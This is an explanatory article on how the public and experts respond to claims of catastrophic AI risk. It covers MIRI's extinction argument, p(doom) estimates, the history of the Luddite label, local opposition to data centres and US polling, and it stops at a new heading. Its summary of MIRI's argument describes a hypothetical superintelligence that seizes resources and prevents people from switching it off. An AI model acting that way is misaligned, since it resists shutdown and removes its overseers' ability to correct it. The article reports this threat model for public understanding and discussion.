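# How the public and experts respond to claims of catastrophic AI risk

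## What is being claimed about AI, and how do people respond?

The extinction claim is that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill all humans. Computer scientists, company executives, philosophers and campaigners have made this claim, some describing extinction as a small chance that deserves attention and others as a near certainty. Since 2023 the claim has spread from specialist forums to newspapers, bestseller lists and the US Senate. It belongs to a wider group of totalising claims, which hold that a single cause will transform or end everything. People respond to such claims in very different ways, which researchers have begun to measure with polls and experiments.

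### The claim and the argument for it

The bluntest claim of catastrophic risk comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that has worked on AI risk for two decades. In *The Problem*, MIRI says it expects human extinction if researchers use anything like present methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including scientific and military ones. The argument has five steps.

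1. AI progress does not stop at the human level. Once computers can do a task at all, they usually go on to do it far better than people. In the space of a year, Go programs went from losing to the weakest professionals to beating the strongest.
2. A very capable system will behave as if it has goals. Long, complicated tasks require something that holds to a target while its plans keep failing. The chess program Stockfish has no feelings about chess, yet it steers every game towards a win.
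3. The goals will be the wrong ones. Developers do not write a modern AI system line by line. They train it, rewarding the behaviour they can see, and they have no reliable way to set or inspect the goals that result.
4. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal. More resources help with almost any goal, and so does making sure that nobody can switch the system off. Humans use the resources and hold the switch. Hatred doesn't come into it.
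5. So nobody should build superintelligence until there is a scientific consensus that it is safe, and governments should enforce a worldwide halt.

MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at upwards of 90% if governments do not respond aggressively and soon. Many people who take the argument seriously give much lower odds. *Artificial Intelligence*, a philosophical review of the case for catastrophic risk by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, says that under certain assumptions, advanced AI systems are likely to seek power in dangerous ways. Because the conclusion depends on those assumptions, two people can find every step of the argument plausible and still reach very different estimates. If someone gives each of the first four steps an 80% chance of holding, provided the ones before it hold, the chance that all four hold is about 41%. At 50% a step, it is about 6%.

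The chain also describes only one route. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes others, because people in policy debates keep asking "But how?" It sorts the scenarios by who intends the killing: a state, an institution, an individual, the AI itself, or nobody. Rejecting the idea of a machine with its own goals therefore doesn't rule out a government or a lone fanatic using AI to make a weapon.

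### What else "AI risk" covers

Most of what people call AI risk has nothing to do with extinction. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, divides the risks into three groups. Malicious use includes scams, cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. Malfunctions range from invented facts to loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Systemic risks include lost jobs and a decline in people's ability to think for themselves. The report mentions human extinction only as an extreme outcome of loss of control, which some experts find plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the danger in time. Someone who tells a pollster "I'm worried about AI" may therefore be thinking of scams rather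 than extinction.

The prediction that superintelligence will end disease, poverty and every other threat to humanity is also totalising, because it makes one cause decide everything. It relies on some of the same premises as the prediction of catastrophe. Anyone who expects AI to cure every disease already accepts the first step of MIRI's argument and probably the second. The two camps disagree mostly about the third.

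People often summarise their position with p(doom), their personal probability that AI leads to catastrophe. The term began as shorthand among AI researchers and in the rationalist community, a loose movement of people interested in reasoning well who gathered around the web forum LessWrong. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), there is no standard method for calculating it, and "doom" may mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or humanity's permanent loss of power. The published figures therefore estimate different things, though lists that put them in one column make them look comparable. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at the AI company Anthropic, gives over 10% for human extinction within a decade. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives 25% for things going "really, really badly", which could leave most people alive. MIRI's 90% assumes that governments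 fail to act. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work behind modern AI, has given more than 50% as his independent impression and 10–20% all things considered.

### How the claim reached the public

Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener raised the worry about catastrophic AI risk in the early days of computing. Most of the public first encountered it on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists signatories including Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Leaders of Meta had not signed.

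The statement was deliberately short. According to its preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a succinct statement might open up discussion. The sentence gives no probability, date, mechanism or policy, so people who disagreed about all four could sign it. That made the list of signatories impressive, but it also left readers to decide for themselves how worried the signatories were.

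MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, took the opposite approach and put their conclusion in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). It went on sale in the United States on 16 September 2025 and became a *New York Times* bestseller. In *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" release day!* (2025), MIRI wrote that a primary goal of the book was to get everyone talking, "not just policymakers and technical folks". A review on Astral Codex Ten, the blog of the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, contrasted this strategy with that of the incrementalists, who think a moderate, cautious tone preserves access to government, universities and industry. MIRI believes the public is tired of cautious tones and would respond to a plain one. The review added that both sides believe what they are saying, so neither has chosen its message purely for effect.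 Some critics found the book compelling, while others thought its argument badly flawed. The claim reached a much larger audience in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning.

### Six responses

*Dismissal out of hand* means rejecting the claim because of how it sounds or who makes it, without examining the argument. The headline of Ball's *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026) rejects the claim by its tone, and the line beneath says that people who work in AI "are not gurus" and that working in the industry makes them less reliable. A reader who stopped there would have a reason to distrust these people but no basis for judging any of the five steps. Suspicion of motive can have the same effect. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, observes that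 extinction warnings can advertise the technology's extraordinary power, and Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, describes the claim as a story that the AI industry has imposed. They may well be right about the motive. Motive matters a good deal when listeners must take an insider's word for what happens in a laboratory, but much less when anyone can check the argument.

*Reasoned disagreement* means examining the argument and rejecting the claim because a particular step fails. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, did a version of this after Coxon appeared on television. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) accepts that AI is already doing harm and that many of the risks are real, sorts Coxon's statements into true and speculative ones, and rejects the claim of extinction by 2030. *Examining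 Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out one objection more exactly, in numbered premises: AI threatens humanity's existence only through human frailty; reducing that frailty would therefore reduce the threat; there are good reasons to reduce it anyway; so scenarios about superintelligence need few resources of their own. This format makes it easier for an opponent to see which premise to dispute, for example by replying that reducing human frailty might help but not enough.

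Some people combine these two responses. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of differing opinions about AI risk, examines the arguments of Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and AI optimist. Andreessen calls the extinction claim unfalsifiable and religious, which would be grounds for rejecting it without examining the argument behind it. But he also disputes a specific step in that argument, saying it is contradictory to imagine an AI powerful enough to destroy the world yet so limited that a bug or blind rule-following derails it. MIRI replies that the system it fears would fully understand what people want and pursue something else.

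*Luddite refusal* treats the claim as part of a general case against AI. The original Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816, and their name is now often used as an insult. Axios noted in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, in September 2026, that Americans were souring on AI over jobs, power bills and data centres long before most of them heard the claim that it could cause extinction. Someone already fighting a local data centre can add extinction to their objections without weighing that claim separately.

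*Alarmed acceptance* means believing the claims and being frightened by them. Axios described an "online panic" that September as millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely calculate the odds of extinction. A researcher at an AI lab may use a 10% p(doom) to express deep uncertainty, but to outsiders it sounded as if Boeing's head of safety had announced a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe for the next generation of aircraft.

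*Acceptance without action* means believing a warning without changing one's behaviour. In *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a pseudonymous blog post, SmarterArticles imagines a reader who hears a safety researcher's warning, mentions it to whoever is in the room, and within the hour asks a chatbot to draft an email. The pattern also appears among industry leaders. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner note that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Amodei and Elon Musk have mentioned p(doom) figures of about 10–25% and continue to build AI. Whether this is acceptance without action depends on whether their companies' safety research counts as action.

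*Measured acceptance* means treating the claim as a real possibility and looking for a proportionate response. Bengio and colleagues take this approach to loss of control over AI. They say that its likelihood is uncertain but that it could be extremely severe, and they conclude that managing it could take substantial preparation. They cover it in one of several sections on risks, between those on unreliable software and the labour market.

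### Two ways to be wrong

The public can ignore a true warning or believe a false one. Bengio and colleagues describe the policymaker's version of this problem as an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. People on each side of the argument tend to focus on one of these mistakes. MIRI thinks a policy of "wait and see" is probably not survivable, while Marcus thinks the constant focus on the end of the world has already made matters worse.

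Ignoring a true warning of extinction would be disastrous, but that is not quite enough reason to believe the warning. Severity alone would support any sufficiently terrible prediction, however weak the evidence, so the probability matters too. Probability estimates are hard to check afterwards, because even if an estimate of 10% for the coming decade were exactly right, humanity would survive nine times out of ten, and most people who remembered the warning would remember it as a false alarm.

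None of the six responses is a mistake in itself. Someone who dismisses a false claim for a bad reason still holds a true belief, and a frightened person may be frightened of something real. The popularity of the claim is also poor evidence about AI, because most people who accept or reject it have judged a headline, a speaker or a mood rather than worked through the five steps. Reasoned disagreement is a partial exception because the objection may be correct, but then the evidence is the objection itself, not the number of people who share it.

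### What opinion research can measure

Researchers distinguish what people believe about an issue from its salience, which is how much it matters to them compared with other issues. Someone can sincerely tell a pollster that AI may end humanity and then vote based on grocery prices. A high level of belief with low salience would produce the behaviour that SmarterArticles describes.

Polarisation means that the views of identifiable groups, such as political parties, are moving further apart. An average can hide this. Suppose a country has two equally large parties, and half of each fears AI. A year later, 70% of one party and 30% of the other fear it. The national figure is still 50%, but the issue now divides the parties.

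Pollsters put the same questions to a sample of people chosen to resemble a population. They can then estimate how many people in that population would pick each answer and, if the wording stays fixed, whether that share is changing. Answers depend heavily on the wording. Pollsters have asked people whether they agree with the 2023 statement, and in one national poll 70% of American voters did. But just as people insure houses they don't expect to burn, a person can agree that preventing extinction should be a global priority while thinking extinction very unlikely.

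Testing whether an argument changes minds requires a different study design. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk that Soares himself gave about the book. Of the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, a third raised their estimate of the risk. These people had chosen to attend, some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, and there was no comparison group that heard something else. The middle answer categories were also so wide that moving up by one could mean a jump of 20 percentage points.

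In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign respondents to read different texts and then ask everyone the same questions. Because the assignment is random, a difference in answers that is too large to be luck must come from the texts. The design's weakness is that respondents read a passage they would never have looked for, usually hear no reply to it, and often answer minutes later. An effect measured this way may be gone by the following week.

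Campaigns more often run message tests, in which audiences rate proposed messages or react to them. A campaigner can learn from such a test which of six slogans people find most convincing, but not whether an untested slogan would have done better. Without a comparison group, the test also cannot show that the winning slogan changed anyone's mind, because people readily give high marks to statements they already believed.

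## Who were the Luddites, and what does the label do in arguments about AI?

Critics often use "Luddite" as an insult for people who warn about AI. The insult assumes that the original Luddites hated machinery and that events proved them wrong. Historians have disputed the first assumption since the 1950s, and the truth of the second depends on whether one judges by what happened to the country or to the workers.

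### What the Luddites did

The Luddite movement began in Nottinghamshire in 1811 among framework knitters, who made stockings and lace on hand-worked machines that many of them rented from their employers. The knitters accepted these frames, which their trade had used for two centuries, but objected that employers were using wide frames to make cheap, shoddy goods, cutting pay, and hiring people who had never served an apprenticeship. The long war with France had also brought unemployment and high prices. Because a 1799 act of Parliament had banned trade unions, the knitters could not legally bargain as a group.

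The knitters tried persuasion first. NPR's *Get with the times*, a feature on the history of the word "Luddite", describes letters in the Nottingham newspapers that asked the masters to change their ways. When that failed, they sent threats and began breaking knitting frames. Macmillan's *The English Luddites and Machine Breaking*, part of a history textbook, quotes a Luddite song calling for "full fashioned work at the old fashioned price" and lists minimum wages among the movement's demands.

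Many of the letters carried the name of Ned Ludd, a supposed general whom no one saw and who was more frightening than a group of knitters. In 1811 the *Nottingham Review* described Ludd as an apprentice near Leicester who smashed his knitting frame with a hammer because his master expected too much of him. Kevin Binfield, who edited an anthology of the Luddites' writings, told NPR that Ludd probably never existed and that the movement had no single leader.

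By 1812 the raids had spread to Yorkshire and Lancashire, where the grievances were different. Yorkshire's croppers were highly skilled men who finished woollen cloth by trimming its surface, and new shearing frames did the same job with far fewer men. The croppers smashed the frames with a sledgehammer they called Enoch, after Enoch Taylor, the local man who built the machines. In Lancashire, weavers attacked steam-powered looms.

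The government sent 12,000 troops, more than Wellington had taken to the Peninsular War in 1808. In March 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime; the penalty had been 7 to 14 years in a penal colony. Lord Byron used his first speech in the House of Lords to oppose the bill. In Yorkshire four Luddites ambushed and killed a mill owner, William Horsfall, and in January 1813 the government put more than 60 men on trial at York for that murder and other crimes. Thirty went free, many for lack of evidence. Three men were hanged for the murder, and others were hanged or sent to penal colonies. Judges seem to have relied on older laws for these sentences and never to have needed the new one. The last well-known raid, on a lace factory in Loughborough, came in 1816.

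### Were they against machines?

For a long time historians treated machine-breaking as an irrational outburst. As late as 1950, a respected book called Luddism "pointless" and "frenzied". A more sympathetic version of this view held that the workers' misery was understandable, but that they were lashing out at mechanisation, which they could neither stop nor understand.

Hobsbawm (1952), in *The machine breakers*, argued that much of the wrecking was "collective bargaining by riot". A strike works only if work stops, which was hard for knitters to ensure because they were scattered across hundreds of cottages, had no strike funds, and lived among people poor enough to take over their jobs. But nobody could work a broken frame, and since it usually belonged to the employer, breaking it cost him money. Hobsbawm was a Marxist who wanted to defend the early labour movement, which is a reason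 to check his evidence, but some of the best of it comes from the knitters' opponents. In 1814 the town clerk of Nottingham reported that destroying frames was perhaps the most effective way the knitters had of coercing the firms that owned the frames.

Other workers had used the tactic on machines that did not threaten their jobs. During a dispute near Newcastle in 1789, striking miners smashed the pumping engines at several collieries. Griffin points out in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots* that deep mining was impossible without those engines, so the miners' jobs depended on them. Rioters could also be selective. In Lancashire between 1778 and 1780, they spared spinning machines with 24 spindles or fewer and destroyed the larger ones, which were suitable only for factories.

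In *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), Thompson set out to rescue the Luddites and other defeated workers from "the enormous condescension of posterity". He wrote that their hostility to industrialism may have been backward-looking and their conspiracies foolhardy, but that they lived through the upheaval and later generations did not. The journalist Brian Merchant, whose book *Blood in the Machine* recounts the rebellion, told NPR that the workers hated "not the machinery itself, but the way the machinery was being used".

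That sentence has become the standard defence of the Luddites. It fits the Nottinghamshire knitters, who were fighting over pay and quality on machines they already used, but it fits the Yorkshire croppers badly. A shearing frame did a cropper's job, and no agreement about how to use it would have kept all the croppers in work. Hobsbawm himself accepted that some of the wrecking expressed real opposition to labour-saving machines, and added that the economist David Ricardo thought such opposition well founded. The history does rule out a hatred of machines in general. Printers gave little trouble over the power press after 1815, because it did not threaten their position, but they fought later typesetting machines that did.

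### How the name became an insult

According to Merchant, the insult dates from the trials, when prosecutors presented the Luddites as misguided vandals, a description business interests found useful. The Luddites' defeat also helped the insult last. "Nobody wants to be associated with a loser", Merchant told NPR. Griffin defines the modern usage as shorthand for someone unthinkingly unwilling to embrace new technology, or even the future.

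MIT Technology Review's *Look Out for the Luddite Label* (1997) observed that people tended to begin even mild criticism of a gadget with "I'm no Luddite, but…", and argued that the label kept thoughtful sceptics out of policy debates. Its example was a panel that an advisory council to President Clinton had assembled to consider putting computers in schools. Nearly all the panellists were known enthusiasts, and the best-known critics were not invited. The example doesn't prove that the label kept the critics out, since the organisers could have excluded them without calling them anything, but it does show that a place in policy discussions was at stake.

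The most public use of the label against AI warnings came in December 2015, when the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, announced ten nominees for its annual Luddite Award, given for what it considered the year's worst obstacles to innovation (ITIF, 2015). Among them were "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse, including the physicist Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. Hawking had told the BBC that an AI able to improve its own design, faster and faster, might leave humans behind, and Musk had called AI "our biggest existential threat". ITIF did not name Bill Gates in its announcement, but IBTimes UK and other outlets reported that he was nominated too. Gates had told the BBC that he was concerned about AI and agreed with Musk, according to Silicon UK. The other nominees had little in common with them or with each other, and included states that banned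 red-light cameras, a campaign group opposed to genetically modified food, and the American paper industry, which was resisting electronic labels.

The AI alarmists won ITIF's Luddite Award with 27% of an online vote. In the announcement (ITIF, 2016), ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, asked whether Hawking and Musk, the most famous winners, were personally Luddites and answered, "No, of course not." He called them pioneers of science and technology and said hardly anyone invested more in AI than Musk.

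But Atkinson also argued that doomsday talk scares policymakers and the public, which erodes support for research and deprives society of the jobs and higher wages that AI would bring. Warnings could have these effects even if they were correct. As a forecast, though, his argument has not done well. *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* (Uko, 2026) found that investment in data centres was still rising after more than ten years of increasingly loud warnings. Investment might have risen faster without them, but the industry is clearly not short of money.

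Calling someone a Luddite implies that they are wrong to object to a new technology because the Luddites objected to new technology and were wrong. Historians have weakened this argument by showing that the Luddites objected to particular machines in particular hands. Even if they had hated every machine, the conclusion would not follow, because a person who objects to everything will sometimes object to something dangerous. At most, the label can establish that the speaker is unreliable, which, like a suspect motive, matters little once anyone can check the argument. Anyone who wants to answer MIRI's five-step case for extinction has to say which step fails, and calling someone a Luddite doesn't do that.

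People often combine the label with a claim that can be checked. David Friedberg, a technology investor who advises the White House, said on a podcast in 2026 that the idea of AI destroying jobs "is a Luddite idea that is being disproven every single day". An economist could check the claim about employment, but the word "Luddite" only describes the people who hold the idea and adds no evidence against it.

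### When the alarm really was mistaken

The insult "Luddite" would be unfair but still useful if alarms about technology were nearly always false. Listeners have limited time, and a rule of thumb that was right 99 times in 100 would be a good one.

The rule has some merit. In 1816 the radical journalist William Cobbett, usually a champion of the poor, told the Luddites that there could be no solid objection to machinery. He argued that an employer who saves on wages in one place spends the money in another, so total output rises. This is broadly what happened over the following century, and Griffin accepts that the machines raised productivity and could create new work by expanding markets. The sociologist Steven Vallas, interviewed for Northeastern Global News' *What would Ned Ludd have to say about artificial intelligence?*, said people were also suspicious of microwave ovens, self-checkout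 tills and the internet at first, but got used to them.

Resistance can also cause real delay. Hobsbawm found that attacks by the shearmen of Wiltshire in 1802 postponed the spread of machinery there. In 1830 farm labourers across southern England destroyed threshing machines, which did not return on anything like the old scale. That was a loss for anyone who cared about cheap bread, but whether it was a loss overall is harder to say. By 1831 Cobbett had changed his mind about threshing machines. He now argued that a parish did better to let labourers thresh by hand if they would otherwise be doing useless work on half-empty stomachs. The economic case for machinery had not been refuted, but Cobbett was considering a particular machine in a place with no other jobs.

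A false alarm about AI could do much more harm than raising the price of bread. If advanced AI would cure diseases, people will die during any pause who would otherwise have lived. Advocates of a halt need to answer this objection. Calling their critics greedy doesn't answer it, just as calling the advocates Luddites doesn't answer their arguments.

Still, the historical record supports weaker conclusions than people draw from it. It contains true alarms as well as false ones. The people who warned about asbestos and leaded petrol were right, and many people died because the response was slow. The rule of thumb looks more reliable than it is if people remember the false alarm about microwaves but forget asbestos. The record also can't show how often warnings of extinction are right. Nobody would survive to remember a correct warning that everyone was about to die, so every such warning that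 anyone remembers was false or premature, whether these warnings are usually foolish or usually sound. A long run of false alarms is a fair reason to ask the next person who raises one for better evidence, but it can't show that their evidence is bad.

Whether the Luddites were wrong depends on what they predicted. Machinery did not impoverish England for good, but it did destroy the trades of many of them. The prosperity their great-grandchildren enjoyed came too late to help them much.

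### Taking the name back

Some critics of technology have adopted the insult. In 1990 the psychologist Chellis Glendinning published "Notes toward a Neo-Luddite Manifesto", which, according to The Conversation, compared the early Luddites with modern people trying to protect their livelihoods and communities. The neo-Luddites of that decade, who included the farmer and novelist Wendell Berry, favoured simple tools, organic farming and local trade. They too insisted that they were not against technology itself.

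Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* (2025) applies the name to the AI debate and argues that the important questions are who decides what AI is for, who benefits and who loses. It calls for clear rules on where employers may monitor workers and where AI may replace human decision-makers, and it urges journalists to stop repeating the industry's claim that all this is inevitable. These demands would make sense even if AI could never kill anyone, and even if it worked rather badly.

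A younger group uses the word in a more personal sense. The Luddite Club began among New York high-school students who swapped their smartphones for flip phones and met in parks to read and make things. It has grown into a nonprofit and an international movement, according to The Nation's *The Luddite Club Is for Everyone* (2026). 404 Media's *Being a Luddite Is Fun Again* describes a march through Lower Manhattan over the Fourth of July weekend in 2026, part of a festival called the Summer of Ludd. The reporter joined about a hundred people in homemade gnome hats who chanted against AI and asked bystanders to put their phones away. Northeastern Global News noted that *The Wall Street Journal* had declared a "Hot Luddite Summer".

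The festival shows how broadly people now use the word "Luddite", though its hundred gnomes and a newspaper's catchphrase are not evidence of a mass movement. Andrew Maynard, a professor at Arizona State University whose remarks appear in ThePrint, said that the original Luddites were concerned mainly with labour, while today's are pushing back against technology that erodes their autonomy. A knitter in 1811 could not have protected his work by personally giving up the knitting frame.

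### Who loses?

The old Luddites and most of the new ones object to how a machine's benefits and harms are distributed, because some people gain while others lose without having had a say. When a mill owner installed a shearing frame, for example, he profited and the croppers lost their jobs. The extinction claim is different because, if MIRI is right about superintelligence, the owner would die along with everyone else.

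Employers could have settled with many of the Luddite knitters by offering better rates, because the knitters broke machines to win concessions. A similar bargain can't settle a dispute over whether AI will cause human extinction, since no rate of pay compensates for extinction and there is no fair way to share it out. The opponents' interests also differ. Mill owners had a plain interest in defeating the Luddites, but the head of an AI company has no interest in being killed by the product, and so must think either that the danger is small or that somebody else would build it anyway.

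The two complaints also rest on different assumptions about AI. Cheap, mediocre AI could ruin a trade, as cheap, mediocre stockings did, while the extinction claim depends on AI becoming extraordinarily capable. A critic who thinks the industry exaggerates what its products can do therefore has reason to take the first complaint more seriously and the second less.

They both object that a few firms are making a decision whose consequences fall on people who never agreed to it. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he accused the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The Brookings essay objects to corporations dictating how a society uses AI. Someone can share the objection about consent without having any opinion on the odds of extinction.

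### Data centres

Opposition to AI becomes practical at the data centres that train and run AI systems, because they are the part of the business that opponents can reach, as knitting frames were for the Luddites. Unlike an AI model, a data centre has an address that an angry resident could visit, and it usually needs permission from a local council.

Opposition to American data centers grew quickly in early 2026. *Q1 2026*, a report from Data Center Watch, which tracks political risks to these projects, counted at least 75 that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March. They were worth about $130 billion, roughly as much as the projects blocked or delayed in all of 2025. Legislators in 14 states proposed statewide moratoriums, and Maine came within one House vote of passing one. Fortune (2026), citing the same research, reported that the number of active opposition groups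 rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833.

The headline totals, however, combine blocked projects with delayed ones. Data Center Watch's earlier summary, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, reported that over two years opponents had blocked $18 billion worth of projects and delayed the other $46 billion. Developers may well have built many of the delayed projects since. The count also hasn't risen steadily. In the second quarter of 2026 it fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). For the third quarter, *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) cites another tracker, Relae, which counts only cancellations and found 16, up from 7 a year earlier. This stricter measure points to real growth, but it can't be used to extend the other series.

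Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, collected several 2026 polls that show clear opposition to data centres. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64% of respondents said building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity bills. Gallup and the Economist/YouGov poll both put opposition to a local data centre at 71% or more, higher than opposition to a nuclear plant.

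The opponents' objections would have been familiar in Nottingham. Data Center Watch found that they were mostly concerned with local matters, such as utility bills, water, noise, property values and green space. Fortune quotes a resident, Lorraine McAvoy, as saying that the cost of new infrastructure doesn't fall on the developer: "It goes to the people, the consumers of the utility." Apart from isolated violence against AI companies, today's opponents have mostly used legal means that the knitters lacked. Data Center Watch (2026), in *Briefing 09/24/2026*, counted 17 ballot measures that had advanced during the year's elections, on subjects including zoning, noise limits, water use and financial guarantees from developers. Most of these are conditions on which a town might approve a data center.

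President Trump said that communities opposing data centres "want to end up being backwards and poor", according to Uko. Like the Luddite Award, the remark is about the opponents' character. It doesn't address McAvoy's claim about the electricity bill, which could be checked against a utility's accounts.

Campaigners against superintelligence can to some extent count a 71% majority as allies. Large AI systems need large data centres, so a town that refuses one helps anyone who wants to slow AI down. Lichtenberg also suggests that the backlash made people more receptive to Coxon's warning, which is plausible, although the evidence so far is mainly the timing. But an opponent who is worried about bills has no reason to remain an ally once the developer agrees to pay them. A local refusal may also do nothing to reduce the global danger. In June 2026 the city of Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a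 one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data centre in neighbouring Hermantown, Minnesota. The moratorium keeps such buildings out of Superior, but it would not protect the city from a superintelligence running on computers across the state line.

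## How many people think AI could end humanity, and how much does it matter to them?

Three national polls of Americans between October 2025 and September 2026 put the share who believed some version of the claim that AI could kill everyone at 53%, then 27%, then 63%. Much of the spread comes from the wording of the questions. The pollsters who got the lowest figure also asked voters about their priorities, and hardly anyone who thought extinction likely named AI as a top issue. People in other countries may answer differently.

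### The main polls

In the first of the three polls, which YouGov (2025) carried out for Yahoo, 53% of adults thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity. Seven months later, a poll by the online magazine The Argument found that 27% of voters thought AI would probably cause human extinction (Jain, 2026).

The London firm Public First ran the third poll, for Politico. In it, 17% of respondents called it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk, and 26% saw a moderate one (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). Those three groups make up the 63%. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none (Landymore, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 2026).

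Other questions have produced figures well outside this range. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of adults said they were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. When YouGov let people pick up to three items from a list of possible causes of human extinction in August 2025, 16% picked AI.

| Poll | Date | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
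|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 14–16 August 2025 | 1,128 citizens | Most likely causes of human extinction, up to three from a list | 16% chose "robots / artificial intelligence" |
| YouGov for Yahoo | 23–27 October 2025 | 1,770 adults | Whether AI is likely to destroy humanity | 53% likely |
| The Argument (Jain) | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
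| Politico (The Express Tribune) | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | How great the risk is that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate |
| Quinnipiac University | Published 30 September 2026 | Adults nationwide | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |

YouGov and Public First report margins of error of two to four percentage points, so sampling error can't explain gaps this large.

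### Why the answers differ so much

Politico's 63% includes people who chose "moderate". Counting only those who saw a significant risk or worse gives 37%, and counting only those who chose "almost certain" gives 17%. The Argument's 27% falls between these two. The gap between the polls may therefore be smaller than it looks, because calling a risk moderate is a much weaker claim than calling an outcome likely, especially when the stakes are high and people take even a small chance seriously. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance could tell Politico's pollster that the risk is moderate, or even significant, and tell The Argument's that extinction is unlikely.

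The word "could" adds to the confusion. A person who is almost certain that AI could destroy humanity may mean only that it is possible, just as a large enough asteroid could. This doesn't show that one American in six thinks it is almost certain to happen.

Questions about concern are harder still to interpret. In April 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were about the possibility that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that ran its own poll that month, pointed out that respondents could have been reporting how probable they thought this was, how bad it would be, or how anxious they felt. Almost anyone could say they were concerned if they meant how bad it would be. Rethink Priorities instead asked how much people worried in daily life about AI's negative effects of any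 kind, and estimated that 72% worried only a little or not at all. Quinnipiac's 2026 question covered more possibilities than YouGov's, because AI only had to "potentially threaten" survival. The rise from YouGov's 46% to Quinnipiac's 73% therefore does not measure how far opinion moved in three years.

The time frame also affects the answers. Most of these questions set none, so a respondent who expects AI to cause extinction centuries from now can truthfully call it likely. In 2023 YouGov found that 44% thought AI was very or somewhat likely to cause extinction at some point. Rethink Priorities asked about specific periods, and estimated that 22% thought extinction at least moderately likely within 50 years and 9% within ten. The two organisations used different answer labels and samples, which may account for some of the gap between 44% and 22%, but the 22% and 9% figures came from the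 same respondents.

In YouGov's August 2025 survey, which had people choose the most likely ways for humanity to end from a list, 55% picked nuclear war, 34% climate change, 26% a pandemic, 22% an asteroid and 16% AI. AI was level with volcanoes and tsunamis, within the margin of error. These answers show how people rank the threats, not how probable they think each one is. Someone who gave AI a 10% chance of ending humanity, and gave nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic 15% each, would leave AI out. Someone who expected humanity to last for millions of years might still pick AI as the least unlikely way for it to end.

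Some pollsters attach a condition to their questions. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, reported that half of Americans thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". People who expect those safeguards can still agree, and significant harm can be far less than extinction.

Politico's pollster surveyed people only days after Jacob Coxon resigned and Dario Amodei called for AI companies to slow down together, and the news probably raised the number who saw a risk. But timing can't explain why The Argument's figure was half of Yahoo's unless belief that AI could end humanity fell sharply over the winter, and no other poll suggests that it did.

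A better explanation may be the difference between "destroy humanity" and "go extinct". "Go extinct" is hard to misread, but "humanity" can also mean the qualities that make people human. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 64% of Americans at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology would "make it too difficult to say what is human and what is not". Someone who worries about this might well say that AI will destroy humanity while expecting everyone to survive. This is a guess, but a survey experiment could test it.

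Headlines add further distortion. Politico's figures show how large people thought the risk was, but Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) presented those ratings as fear, and Landymore's headline two days later presented them as terror. A person can rate a risk as moderate without being afraid of it.

### Unease about AI in general

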